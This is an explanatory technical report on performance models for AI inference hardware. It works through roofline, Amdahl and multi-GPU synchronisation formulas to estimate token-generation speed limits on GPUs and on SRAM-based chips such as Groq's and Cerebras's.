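# Specialised AI hardware and the limits of performance models: how to judge whether neuromorphic and other custom chips change them

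## What a performance model is and what today's models assume

Most artificial-intelligence (AI) systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many small calculations at the same time. Specialised AI hardware covers the alternatives: chips built only for neural networks, chips inspired by the brain's organisation, and circuits that compute with analogue signals or light. GPUs still earn roughly 80% of the revenue from AI chips, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). Estimates of how fast AI could run therefore mostly describe GPUs and chips that work like them, and may not hold for other kinds of chip.

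The estimates come from performance models, which are formulas that predict how much time or other resources a computation needs from properties of the program and the hardware. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) gives a classic one, in which a program's running time equals the number of instructions, times the clock cycles per instruction, times the length of a cycle. (A clock cycle is one beat of the electrical pulse that keeps a digital chip's circuits in step.) Engineers at the computer maker DEC used this model to compare two styles of processor. The more complicated style needed about 75% as many instructions but five to six times as many cycles for each, so the simpler style was about four times faster.

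Many models in use for AI are deliberately cruder than this. They identify the resource that runs out first and compute the speed at which it does, which gives a limit on performance rather than a prediction of measured speed. Williams, Waterman and Patterson defended this approach in *Roofline*, the 2008 paper behind most of today's estimates, writing that a model "need not be perfect, just insightful."

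### Why clock rates levelled off

Single-thread performance is how fast hardware completes a sequence of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. For decades it rose largely because shrinking transistors allowed faster clocks. Robert Dennard of IBM described the method in the early 1970s, and *The Future of Microprocessors* (Borkar and Chien, 2011) gives the figures. About every two years, manufacturers cut a transistor's dimensions by 30%, which doubled the number that fit in a given area and made each one switch about 40% faster. Designers also lowered the supply voltage by 30%. Since power depends on the square of the voltage, each transistor drew half as much power even at the higher speed. A chip with twice the transistors, running 40% faster, therefore used no more power than the old one. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

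It ended because transistors leak current even when switched off. A transistor starts to conduct at a threshold voltage, and the recipe required that threshold to fall along with the supply voltage. But leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops. Once it made up a substantial part of a chip's power, designers could not lower the threshold further, so they could not keep lowering the supply voltage either. Packing in more transistors and running them faster now meant more heat per square millimetre.

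The dates given for this vary, partly because they refer to different things. Herb Sutter, writing in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's in 2005, saw clock speeds flatten sharply around the beginning of 2003. The earlier trend pointed to 10 GHz (ten billion cycles a second), but Intel's chips ran at 3.4 GHz. Hennessy and Patterson look at power per square millimetre and find that Dennard scaling slowed significantly in 2007 and had almost gone by 2012. *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors, puts the stall in clock rates as early as 2000, but shows that circuits kept switching faster afterwards. Earlier designers had raised clock rates by splitting each instruction into more, shorter stages, over 30 of them in one Pentium 4. This used so much energy that later designers went back to fewer stages. Power therefore limited clock rates more than transistor switching speed did.

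This sharply slowed performance growth for ordinary programs. Hennessy and Patterson's chart shows annual growth of 52% in the best period, then 23%, 12%, and finally 3%.

### Parallelism and its limit

Manufacturers still had more transistors every generation, and they spent them on several processors (cores) per chip. That helps only where a program has work to do side by side. Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, states how much it helps:

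S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original running time that benefits, s is the factor by which that share speeds up, and S is the speedup of the whole job. Take a job of 100 minutes, 95 of which can run in parallel. Ten processors cut the 95 minutes to 9.5, so with the 5 serial minutes the job takes 14.5 minutes, a speedup of 6.9. A thousand processors give a speedup of 19.6. No number of processors reaches 20, the limit Saylor Academy derives for the same case. With even 1% serial work, the formula gives a speedup of only 39 on 64 processors (Hennessy and Patterson put it at about 35), while all 64 keep drawing power.

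Amdahl (1967) used no equations. The argument began from an observation that about 40% of the instructions in real workloads went on "data management housekeeping", which looked inherently sequential. Special-purpose machines might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third, so parallel hardware could gain a factor of five to seven at most. One qualification came later. The law holds the size of the problem fixed, and people who get a bigger machine often give it a bigger problem, in which the serial share is smaller. A note by Justin Rattner of Intel beside the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper makes this point. It rescues parallel computing for large simulations, and for serving many users at once, but not for someone waiting for one particular answer. (The law covers any partial speedup, including that of an AI agent which spends part of its time waiting for other software; that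 calculation comes later.)

The other way to use the transistors was specialisation. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy handling instructions and moving data. Borkar and Chien report that circuits wired for one particular algorithm or data format can be 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as a general-purpose design. Until the 2000s few developers bothered with such hardware, because next year's general-purpose processor might overtake it. That reason disappeared when single-thread performance stopped rising.

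### The roofline model

A computation needs both arithmetic and data, and either can run short. The roofline model of Williams and colleagues compares the two. If the chip can do arithmetic while the next data are on their way, then

time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

where bandwidth is the number of bytes that the memory delivers per second. Which of the two is larger depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations that the program performs for each byte it reads. The original paper works through an AMD Opteron processor with a peak of 17.6 billion operations a second and a memory that delivers 15 billion bytes. A program that performs one operation per byte can reach only 15 billion operations a second, so it is memory-bound. At two operations per byte the memory could feed 30 billion, more than the processor can do, and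 the program is compute-bound. The changeover comes a little above one operation per byte.

AMD's next Opteron had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate but the same memory bandwidth. The point where the limit changes from memory bandwidth to arithmetic moved to 4.4 operations per byte, and programs that do less than 1 operation per byte gained nothing from the new chip. The same happens with many AI chips that their makers advertise by operations per second.

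Language models are an extreme case. A language model is a neural network that produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine its output. Each new token takes one forward pass, a run of the input through all the network's layers, in which each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. With weights of two bytes each, the intensity is about one operation per byte. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the figures for an Nvidia A100, a GPU that performs 312 trillion operations and reads about 2 trillion bytes a second, and so needs about 150 operations per byte to stay busy. For a model with 7 billion weights, or 14 billion bytes, reading the weights takes about 7 milliseconds per token, and the arithmetic takes less than a twentieth of a millisecond. The reading time limits one user to about 145 tokens a second, although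 the arithmetic units could supply about 22,000.

Real systems fall short of even the lower number, by varying amounts. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion weights generating text for a single user. An Nvidia L4 reached 81% of its peak memory bandwidth. The far more powerful H100 reached 27% of its own peak, mainly because the CPU took too long to launch each small piece of work. So a new chip that beats a GPU's measured speed may still be slower than the GPU could be with better software.

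### One token after another

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt, and the hardware can process all the prompt's tokens together because they are available from the start. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so each forward pass must finish before the next can start. The work within a pass is also sequential. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that a typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that must happen in order. This is why a chip that runs at over a billion clock cycles per second can still take milliseconds to produce a token.

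Confusing serial speed with throughput is probably the easiest mistake to make with a vendor's figures. Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives, the language-model counterpart of single-thread performance. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second across all users of a system. In *How Fast Can We Perform a Forward Pass?*, Steinhardt (2022) explains that if a thousand forward passes run in parallel and each takes a second, the time for a forward pass is one second, not a millisecond.

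Operators raise throughput by batching, or processing several requests together so that the weights are read once for all of them. The number of requests processed together is the batch size. In Steinhardt's example, an A100 multiplies an input by a stack of 16 matrices. With one input, reading the matrices takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6. With 256 inputs, the whole job takes about 400 microseconds. Throughput rises about 200-fold, but each user waits slightly longer.

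More chips can help one user, depending on how they divide the work. If each chip takes some of the layers, as in an assembly line, a token still has to pass through every layer in turn and arrives no sooner. If the chips split every layer between them, each has fewer weights to read and the token does arrive sooner, but the chips must then exchange partial results before the next layer can begin. That exchange is called synchronisation. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study of these limits from Nvidia, calculate what this does for Llama 3 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights. Eight chips give one user at most 86 tokens a second, and 128 chips give 776: sixteen times the hardware for nine times the serial speed. Filled with as many users as its memory can hold, the same 128-chip system produces 337,000 tokens a second, at 28 for each user. Both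 numbers are correct descriptions of one machine. (The next section gives the full formula for the time per token.)

### ASICs and neuromorphic chips

An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed for one kind of work. Hennessy and Patterson reserve the term for chips with a single function and code that rarely changes, and they call programmable chips for one field "domain-specific architectures". Patel and Singh count both as ASICs, including Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and this broader sense is common in writing about AI. The first TPU, in service since 2015, gets its gains from a grid that takes up much of its area and performs 65,536 multiply-and-add steps per cycle on 8-bit numbers, and from 24 megabytes of on-chip memory that software controls directly. On six of Google's common workloads, it ran 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor,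 on less than half the power. It still fetched its weights from separate memory, so the roofline model applies to it unchanged, and being an ASIC does not by itself put a chip outside the usual estimates. The drawback of specialisation is that such chips lose efficiency when a new model uses an operation their designers did not provide for, as Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) note in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*.

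A neuromorphic chip borrows from the brain's organisation, usually by keeping memory beside computation and working only when signals arrive. Aimone (2025), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, defines it as circuits that directly compute the behaviour of neurons and the connections between them, with all the memory they need in the same place. The program is the network itself, laid out across the hardware, so the chip does not keep fetching instructions from outside. Neurons communicate by spikes, brief signals that a neuron sends only when its input meets some condition such as crossing a threshold, so a silent neuron causes almost no work. One drawback of this design is that a larger network needs a larger machine, rather than just more memory as on a conventional computer. Aimone adds that existing chips sit somewhere between this ideal and a conventional computer. On Intel's Loihi, for example,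 many neurons share one core and its local memory, and below the level of the core the design is close to an ordinary specialised processor. We can therefore infer very little about a chip's speed from the fact that it is called neuromorphic.

### Six assumptions to check

Whether a custom chip changes a performance model depends on whether it breaks one of the model's assumptions. Estimates of AI speed usually rest on six.

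1. The processor fetches the weights from separate memory. On GPUs this is HBM, stacks of large memory beside the processor. Williams and colleagues stated the assumption openly in 2008, when they expected the traffic to off-chip memory to remain the usual constraint. Two kinds of hardware challenge it: chips that hold all the weights in SRAM, the small and much faster memory on the processor itself, and in-memory computing, which does the arithmetic inside the memory array that stores the weights.

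2. Sharing work between chips costs about a microsecond per exchange. Davies and colleagues find that synchronisation has to be about this fast, or extra memory bandwidth goes to waste. Very large chips that need fewer exchanges, or faster links, would change the figure.

3. Every token uses every active weight. The word "active" allows for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Within those, the usual formula counts two operations and one read for each weight. Neuromorphic chips aim to skip the weights whose input is silent.

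4. Arithmetic is digital and exact to a set precision. Precision fixes how many bytes a weight occupies, so going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the reading time by a factor of four. In analogue circuits noise takes the place of a fixed precision, and a speed figure for one means little without the accuracy of its results.

5. Clock rates stay near today's. They have done so for two decades because of power. A technology that switches with far less energy could reopen the matter.

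6. Hardware improves along a steady trend. This one enters forecasts, not the calculation for a chip that already exists. The end of Dennard scaling is the obvious warning, since a trend that had held for some thirty years gave way within a few.

A broken assumption can move an estimate either way. Steinhardt listed the assumptions behind the forward-pass calculation and worked out the direction for each. A better way of dividing up the matrices would make the true time shorter, while an overlooked bottleneck would make it longer. Removing one limit also doesn't make a computation arbitrarily fast, because other limits remain. Suppose a new chip matched the A100 in arithmetic but needed no time to read its weights. For the model with 7 billion weights, the time per token could fall from 7 milliseconds to about 0.045, a gain of roughly 150 times. Arithmetic would prevent any further gain,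 and delays in launching the work might limit the gain well before that point.

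## Calculate the speed limit of a GPU cluster

In *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025), Erdil, of the research group Epoch AI, applies the roofline model to a language model that runs on one GPU:

time per token = the larger of (W ÷ M) and (2nb ÷ C)

W is the size of the weights in bytes and M is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. In the second term, n is the number of weights, b is the batch size, and C is the number of operations the GPU can perform per second. The factor of 2 is for each weight's multiplication and addition.

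### One GPU

For a single user, the memory term nearly always decides. Patel and Singh apply it to a phone. A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each occupies 4 gigabytes (GB), and a phone's memory delivers about 77 GB a second, so the limit is about 19 tokens a second. Current flagship phones do run at roughly that speed. A larger example is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, or 140 GB at 16 bits. An H100 reads 3,350 GB a second and would need 42 milliseconds per token, which makes 24 tokens a second. (In practice the model would not fit, since an H100 has only 80 GB of memory.)

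Batching lets more users share each reading of the weights, but every user adds arithmetic. The reading and the arithmetic take equally long at a batch size of pC ÷ 2M, where p is the number of bytes per weight. With 16-bit weights, that is about 156 users on an A100 and 300 on an H100. Until the batch reaches that size, adding users lowers the cost per token without increasing the time per token. After that, more users only make everyone wait longer, so Erdil recommends sending the extra requests to another copy of the model.

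A faster clock doesn't help much at small batch sizes either. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simulated a generic AI chip serving a batch of eight. Raising the clock from 600 to 1,400 megahertz shortened prefill but left the time per generated token unchanged, because the chip spent most of that time waiting for memory.

Long prompts complicate this picture. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far in a KV cache, and reads them to generate each new token. Each user has a separate cache, so a single read can't serve the whole batch, as it can with the weights. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, whose weights take up 244 GB. Its cache grows by about 360 KB per token, which comes to 36 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. With seven such users, the GPUs spend longer reading caches than reading weights.

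In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of weights to read also depends on the batch, because different users' tokens use different sub-networks. If each token activates one in s sub-networks at random, a batch of b tokens uses, on average, a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of the sub-networks. With s = 32, a single user's token uses 3% of them, while a batch of 32 uses 64%. The usual shortcut of counting only "active" weights is therefore accurate for one user but increasingly underestimates the weights read as the batch grows.

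### Many GPUs with fast connections

Steinhardt's 2022 model estimates how fast a forward pass can get when many GPUs split every layer between them and all stay busy. It makes three assumptions:

- A. Engineers split each matrix into square blocks and give each GPU one block.
- B. Every operation that takes much time can do a lot of arithmetic per byte once the batch is large.
- C. The limit is always arithmetic, memory bandwidth, or the network connection of a single machine. Caches, links between GPUs inside a machine and congestion elsewhere in the cluster never matter.

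Steinhardt conceded that B was already somewhat false, because of the KV cache.

Suppose a GPU holds a block of m by m weights and multiplies it by b inputs at once. It performs 2m²b operations. With two bytes per number, it reads 2m² bytes of weights and moves another 4mb bytes of inputs and outputs. For the arithmetic units to stay busy, the arithmetic has to take at least as long as the memory traffic:

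2m²b ÷ C ≥ (2m² + 4mb) ÷ M

This simplifies to 1/b + 2/m ≤ M/C. The smallest job that satisfies it has m and b both equal to 3C/M. Putting those values into 2m²b ÷ C gives the time for one matrix multiplication:

time = 54C² ÷ M³

The multiplication time doesn't depend on the width of the model, because a wider matrix is spread across more GPUs. Doubling the memory bandwidth makes the multiplication eight times as fast. Doubling only the arithmetic rate makes it take four times as long, because the GPUs must stay busy, and a GPU with faster arithmetic needs a much bigger block and batch to avoid waiting for data.

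If the network between machines is too slow for this, the blocks have to be larger and the time becomes 8C²G ÷ (B²(M − B/√G)), where G is the number of GPUs in each machine and B is the machine's network bandwidth. Steinhardt's worked example uses machines with eight A100s each and a high-end network connection of 2 trillion bytes a second. The second formula applies here and gives 1.2 microseconds, compared with 0.7 from the first.

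Steinhardt then allowed for real conditions. GPUs in well-engineered systems typically achieve 30% to 50% of their peak arithmetic rate, a share called utilisation. Latency, the fixed delay before data start to arrive, adds about 1.5 microseconds. With both included, each multiplication takes 4 to 5 microseconds. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, needs 160 multiplications in sequence, so a forward pass takes about 0.7 milliseconds. That would give each user about 1,400 tokens a second on a cluster of about 500 to 2,000 GPUs.

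The model also implies that an operator can increase speed by more than the cost per token rises. If the operator divides both the block size m and the batch size b by k, each GPU has k³ times less arithmetic to do but only k² times less data to move. The GPU then spends most of its time waiting for data, so utilisation falls by a factor of k, and the pass gets k² times faster. At twice the cost per token, an operator would get tokens four times as fast.

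Steinhardt noted that latency would eventually limit this speedup but left it out of the formula. In the A100 example, latency already matters at k = 2. At 40% utilisation, the multiplication takes 3 microseconds and latency adds 1.5, for a total of 4.5. With k = 2, the multiplication time falls to 0.75 microseconds and the total to 2.25, so the speed doubles, while the formula predicts that it quadruples. With k = 10, the total is 1.53 microseconds, about a threefold speedup compared with the hundredfold one the formula predicts.

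### Adding the delay of each exchange

Erdil asks why providers do not sell much faster token generation if speed is this cheap. The limit comes from synchronisation, because after each matrix multiplication the GPUs have to add up their partial results before they can start the next one.

If R GPUs form a ring and each passes data to its neighbour, adding up their results takes R − 1 hops, and sending the totals to every GPU takes another R − 1. When engineers cut the matrices into square blocks, only about √N of the N GPUs take part in any one exchange. If each hop takes time t, an exchange takes about 2t(√N − 1). Erdil takes t to be 1 microsecond, close to the shortest time Nvidia's communication software can achieve.

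A standard layer needs four exchanges. Two belong to attention, the part of the layer that looks back at earlier tokens, and two to the feed-forward part that follows it. (Steinhardt counted only two matrix multiplications per layer.) Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so every token requires 320 exchanges, one after another. Provided that the batch is small enough for reading to take longer than arithmetic, the time per token is

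time = 2a(√N − 1) + T ÷ N

where a is the hop time multiplied by the number of exchanges, and T is the time that a single GPU would need to read all the weights. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, a is 0.32 milliseconds and T is 41.8 milliseconds. The formula then gives these results:

| GPUs | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 0 | 24 |
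| 8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 236 |
| 104 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 159 |

Adding GPUs helps until the time it saves on reading is less than the time it adds to the exchanges. To find the best number, set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives a/√N = T/N², and so

best N = (T ÷ a)^(2/3)

shortest time = 3 × a^(2/3) × T^(1/3) − 2a

In this calculation, the fastest setup uses 26 GPUs and takes 4.2 milliseconds per token. Erdil's table, which uses very slightly different inputs, gives 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. It also gives 966 tokens a second on 11 GPUs for Llama 3 8B, and 86 on 79 GPUs for Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights. These results are for H100s with 16-bit weights, short prompts and hops of 1 microsecond, and any of those could change.

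The last row shows why the k² trade stops working. Quadrupling the cluster from 26 to 104 GPUs cuts the reading time to a quarter, but the time spent on exchanges more than doubles, and the user gets slower service than before. By the same formula, the exchanges alone would take almost 14 milliseconds on Steinhardt's cluster of 512 GPUs, twenty times Steinhardt's figure of 0.7 milliseconds for the entire forward pass. Engineers would connect that many GPUs as a tree, which needs fewer hops than a ring, so the true time should be lower. Still, a forward pass of 0.7 milliseconds on hundreds of A100s looks out of reach for a model of this size.

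Erdil's formula gets the effect of model size about right, which is one reason to take it seriously. Larger models tend to be deeper as well as wider, with the number of layers growing roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights. The formula then implies that the shortest time per token grows as the square root of the number of weights. Google engineers measured best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Scaling up from the 4 milliseconds of the smallest model, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 for the larger two. Google ran those tests on its own TPUs, not GPUs, so they support the form of the formula more than its constants.

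### Faster links or faster memory?

The formula for the shortest time makes it easy to test an improvement in hardware. The exchange time a enters with the power 2/3 and the reading time T only with the power 1/3, so faster links should help more than faster memory. For Llama 3 70B:

| Change to the hardware | Limit (tokens per second) | Best number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 236 | 26 |
| Hops ten times faster | 1,015 | about 120 |
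| Memory ten times faster | 617 | about 6 |
| Both | about 2,360 | 26 |

A chip with ten times the memory bandwidth would therefore raise the limit about 2.6-fold if nothing else changed. Multiplying today's speed by the ratio of the bandwidths would greatly overestimate the new chip's speed. The faster memory would also reduce the number of chips needed from 26 to about six. If one chip could hold the whole model and read it in less than 0.32 milliseconds, the best number of chips would be one. With no exchanges between chips, the speed would again rise in proportion to bandwidth.

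Lower precision has the same effect as faster memory. Halving the bytes per weight halves T, which should make generation about 26% faster, because speed scales with the cube root of 1/T. For settings that an operator might choose on price as well as speed, Erdil's more detailed model gives 83 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit. Cutting the bytes to a quarter therefore raises speed by less than 50%, whereas on a single GPU, which has no other GPUs to exchange data with, it could in principle make generation four times as fast.

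These results depend on the time per exchange, the least certain number in the calculation. In the simple formula, an exchange among 26 GPUs takes about 8 microseconds. The estimates in Nvidia's software library for such exchanges start, for a tree-shaped network, at 6.8 microseconds and add 1.2 for each further GPU in a machine and 10 for each doubling of the number of machines. For 24 GPUs in three machines, this comes to about 17 microseconds, or more than 5 milliseconds per token for the exchanges alone. Davies and colleagues use an equation of the same form but assume only 1.5 microseconds for a whole exchange, so their speed limits are several times higher than Erdil's.

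Network engineers do not seem to expect a drastic change soon. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) calculates that if a fast service produced a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and exchanges took up at most a tenth of that time, each exchange would have to finish within 4 to 10 microseconds. This is a design target for an illustrative system, not a measurement, but the range includes the 8 microseconds in Erdil's simple formula.

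### What the simple formula leaves out

Erdil's fuller model uses Nvidia's latency estimates and assumes that GPUs sustain 75% of their peak memory bandwidth and 70% of their peak arithmetic rate. It adds about 4 microseconds for starting each kernel, a small program that the GPU runs for one operation. It also accounts for the volume of data in the exchanges, which grows with the batch. With 100 users per GPU, the data can add some 16 microseconds to every exchange. Fast service therefore requires small batches, which make each token more expensive. The simple formula leaves this out, so it implies that the fastest possible service costs only about three times as much as the cheapest, which Erdil calls unrealistic.

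For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, the fuller model gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second on 24 H100s. This is well below the simple formula's 236, even though the weights take up half as many bytes as in that calculation. On A100s, the fuller model gives 132. The H100 is a generation newer and has about 1.6 times the A100's memory bandwidth, but its limit is only 15% higher.

Providers can exceed these figures by making one forward pass yield several tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is possible because the drafts are available together, like the tokens of a prompt. The rule for accepting drafts gives the text the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80%, four drafts give about three tokens per pass.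 Speed increases by less than that because the small model also takes time to run. Erdil estimates that the method raises the 152 tokens a second to 189. For Llama 3.1 405B, with settings chosen for price as well as speed, it roughly doubles the speed, from 35 tokens a second to 71.

In 2024, the fastest service that ran Llama 3 70B on Nvidia GPUs delivered about 150 tokens a second. The simple formula allows that speed, but the fuller model could not reproduce the provider's combination of speed and price without speculative decoding. Erdil allows that the provider may instead have had faster communication software than the model assumes. When a measured speed exceeds a calculated limit, the cause may therefore be something other than the hardware.

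In both versions of the model, a GPU does nothing useful during an exchange. A real GPU cannot start the next multiplication without its inputs, but it could fetch some of the weights while it waits. One layer of Llama 3 70B takes up 1.75 GB and each H100 has a 50-megabyte cache, so 35 GPUs could hold a full layer in their caches. If they overlapped reading and exchanging perfectly, the limit on 35 GPUs would rise from about 230 to 320 tokens a second. Perfect overlap is optimistic, but some software already overlaps the two partially. *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes software in which some of a GPU's threads handle communication in the background while the others start on the next instruction.

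### How close real GPUs come

The one-GPU formula is the easiest part to test. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (May 2026), Josef Chen ran three models on four kinds of Nvidia GPU, with prompts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. For Qwen 2.5 7B with the shortest prompt, the formula gives 51 milliseconds per token on an L4, and Chen measured 63. On an H100 it gives 4.6 milliseconds, but Chen measured 17. The L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth and the H100 only 27%, so the H100 was less than four times as fast despite having 11 times the bandwidth.

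This held for more than one model. Across all the tests, the software used a smaller share of peak bandwidth on GPUs with faster memory: the median was 69% on the L4, 52% on the L40S, 28% on the A100 and 26% on the H100.

Chen attributes this to the CPU, which has to launch each of the nearly 300 kernels needed for a token. On an L4, each kernel runs for so long that the launch delay hardly matters. On an H100, the kernels finish quickly and the GPU has to wait for the next launch. To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of launches once and then replays it with little work for the CPU. Chen decided beforehand that the explanation would fail if the H100 gained less than about 15% or the L4 gained more than that. Over ten fresh sessions, the H100 got 26% faster, going from 14.8 milliseconds per token to 11.8. The L4 got 3% faster.

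The test came out as Chen predicted, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained. The H100 was about 10 milliseconds slower than the formula's minimum, and replaying the launches saved 3 milliseconds. Even with replay, the H100 used only about 39% of its bandwidth.

*ForgeMegakernel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the remainder. It found that a kernel still takes time on the GPU after the CPU's part is removed. Each of the main kernels took about 4.6 microseconds to start up and wind down, and no part of the GPU could begin the next kernel until the slowest part had finished the current one. With SGLang, a well-tuned program for serving models, an H100 reached 73% to 74% of its peak bandwidth on Qwen3 8B, a similar model. When AI coding agents merged all the steps of a forward pass into a single "megakernel", the H100 reached 80% to 84%. The 27% therefore reflects the ordinary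 PyTorch software that Chen used, and is a poor basis for comparing the H100 with another chip.

These delays slow smaller models more, because each step is shorter. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Llama 3.2 1B, which occupies 2.48 GB. An H100 could read that 1,350 times a second. But the model has 16 layers, each with seven kernels, and if every kernel wastes 5 microseconds, the speed drops to about 770 passes a second. The paper's megakernel starts loading the next weights while the previous step is finishing. It used 78% of the H100's bandwidth, while two popular serving programs used at most half.

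Commercial systems have the same problem. Cohere's coding model North Mini Code uses 3.3 billion weights per token. The company's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) puts the model's limit on one H100 at about 470 tokens a second. For a single user, the serving program vLLM reached 185 tokens a second, and Cohere's megakernel reached 292.

Software also determines how much an operator gains from lower precision. On the L4, where bandwidth is the constraint, Chen tried three ways of running Qwen 2.5 7B with weights of about 4 bits. Each should have cut the time per token to about a quarter of the original 62 milliseconds. One took 59 milliseconds, another took 45, and the third, whose kernels were written for that type of GPU, took 17.

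Better software does not close the whole gap. Spector and colleagues also ran their megakernel on a B200, a newer Nvidia GPU whose memory is in theory fast enough for about 3,000 passes a second. Each pass took around 600 microseconds, so the GPU ran at little more than half that speed. It spent only 30 of those microseconds waiting for weights, and about 250 storing the results of one step, checking that they were ready and loading them for the next. These exchanges between parts of a single chip slow it down in the same way that exchanges between GPUs slow down a cluster. For a model this small, memory that delivered the weights instantly would have made the pass only about 5% shorter.

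## Recalculate the limit for chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

A GPU cluster spends most of its time per token on reading weights and exchanging partial results. Two commercial designs cut the reading time to microseconds by keeping all the weights in SRAM. Groq's chips, which Nvidia obtained in a $20 billion deal in December 2025, are small, and many of them share one model. Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. (Taalas's chips and IBM's NorthPole also keep weights on the chip, and later sections cover them.)

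### What SRAM gains and gives up

SRAM is fast because a chip can read many small blocks of it at once. But each bit usually takes six transistors, whereas the DRAM in HBM needs one transistor and a capacitor, so a chip has room for much less SRAM. The table below shows this trade-off between bandwidth and capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives Groq's figures and the capacity of Nvidia's Rubin GPU, SemiAnalysis gives Rubin's bandwidth, and Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, describe the Cerebras wafer.

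| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | HBM | 80 GB | 3.35 | 24 milliseconds |
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM | 288 GB | 20.5 | 14 milliseconds |
| Groq LP30 | SRAM | 0.5 GB | about 156 | 3 microseconds |
| Cerebras CS-4, one wafer | SRAM | 44 GB | 43,000 | 1 microsecond |

The last column, capacity divided by bandwidth, is the longest a chip full of weights can take to read them for one token. On the two SRAM chips, this time is so short that reading the weights no longer limits speed, as it does under assumption 1, where the processor fetches them from separate memory. But a model needs many more of these chips. A Rubin GPU has 576 times the memory of an LP30, and a model with 31 billion 8-bit weights needs about 62 LP30s just to store them.

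The two designs change assumption 2, the time spent sharing work between chips, in different ways. Groq makes each exchange faster. Its chips have no caches and do not predict which instruction comes next, so a compiler can schedule every operation to the exact clock cycle before the program runs. Data takes about 350 nanoseconds to travel between chips, about a third of the microsecond Erdil assumed for a hop between GPUs.

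Cerebras makes fewer exchanges because a wafer can hold a whole layer, including all the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts layer. Partial results within the layer travel over the wafer's own wiring, which Cerebras says has over 200 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's links between GPUs. Only the layer's output goes to the next wafer. This handover is slower than Groq's. Xie and colleagues give 5 microseconds for the older CS-3 system, and for the CS-4 they give 3 microseconds through a network switch or 2 over a direct link. They think the delay rules out splitting a layer's sub-networks between wafers, and that the only practical arrangement is pipeline parallelism, in which each wafer processes its own part of the model and passes the output to the next.

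That calls for a different formula from the one for GPUs:

time per token = (W ÷ M) + (N × h) + delays on the wafers

W is the number of bytes needed for one token, M is the bandwidth of a single wafer, N is the number of wafers and h is the time for one handover. Only one wafer at a time works on a given token, so extra wafers do not reduce the time spent reading those bytes. They make room for a larger model, but each one adds a handover. The third term can also be large. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute* notes that the time a core needs to fetch data depends heavily on how far away the data are on the wafer.

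### The LIMINAL study

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *LIMINAL*, calculated how fast various kinds of hardware could generate text. This is the latest version of the Nvidia study that supplied the limits for Llama 3 405B in the first section. Its equation adds one term to the roofline model:

time per token = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic rate) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth), plus exposed latency

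The rates are totals for all the chips, and the bytes include the KV cache. Exposed latency is delay that the hardware cannot overlap with other work. It is mainly the number of exchanges multiplied by the time for each. With few users, the arithmetic units are busy at most 1% of the time. The predictions differed from measurements on existing hardware by 7.6% on average.

The study's first version compared five kinds of hardware. The baseline was a chip with HBM3 memory and a bandwidth of 4 TB per second. The second used newer HBM4 memory, and the third used 3D-stacked DRAM with eight times the baseline bandwidth. The fourth used only SRAM, with 30 times the baseline bandwidth, which is about the most that one ordinary chip can deliver. The fifth was a wafer-scale design with especially fast data exchange. The SRAM and wafer-scale designs had so little memory capacity that large models needed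 enormous systems, and in some cases the cache for a long prompt did not fit.

In an undated talk, Sankaralingam, in *Serving Intelligence*, one of the study's authors, gives revised results for HBM3 chips:

| Model | Tokens per second for one user, 8 chips | Same, 128 chips | Total for many users, 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 381 | 2,100 | 26,000 |
| Llama 3 405B | 80 | 780 | 16,000 |
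| DeepSeek V3 | 522 | 2,400 | 114,000 |

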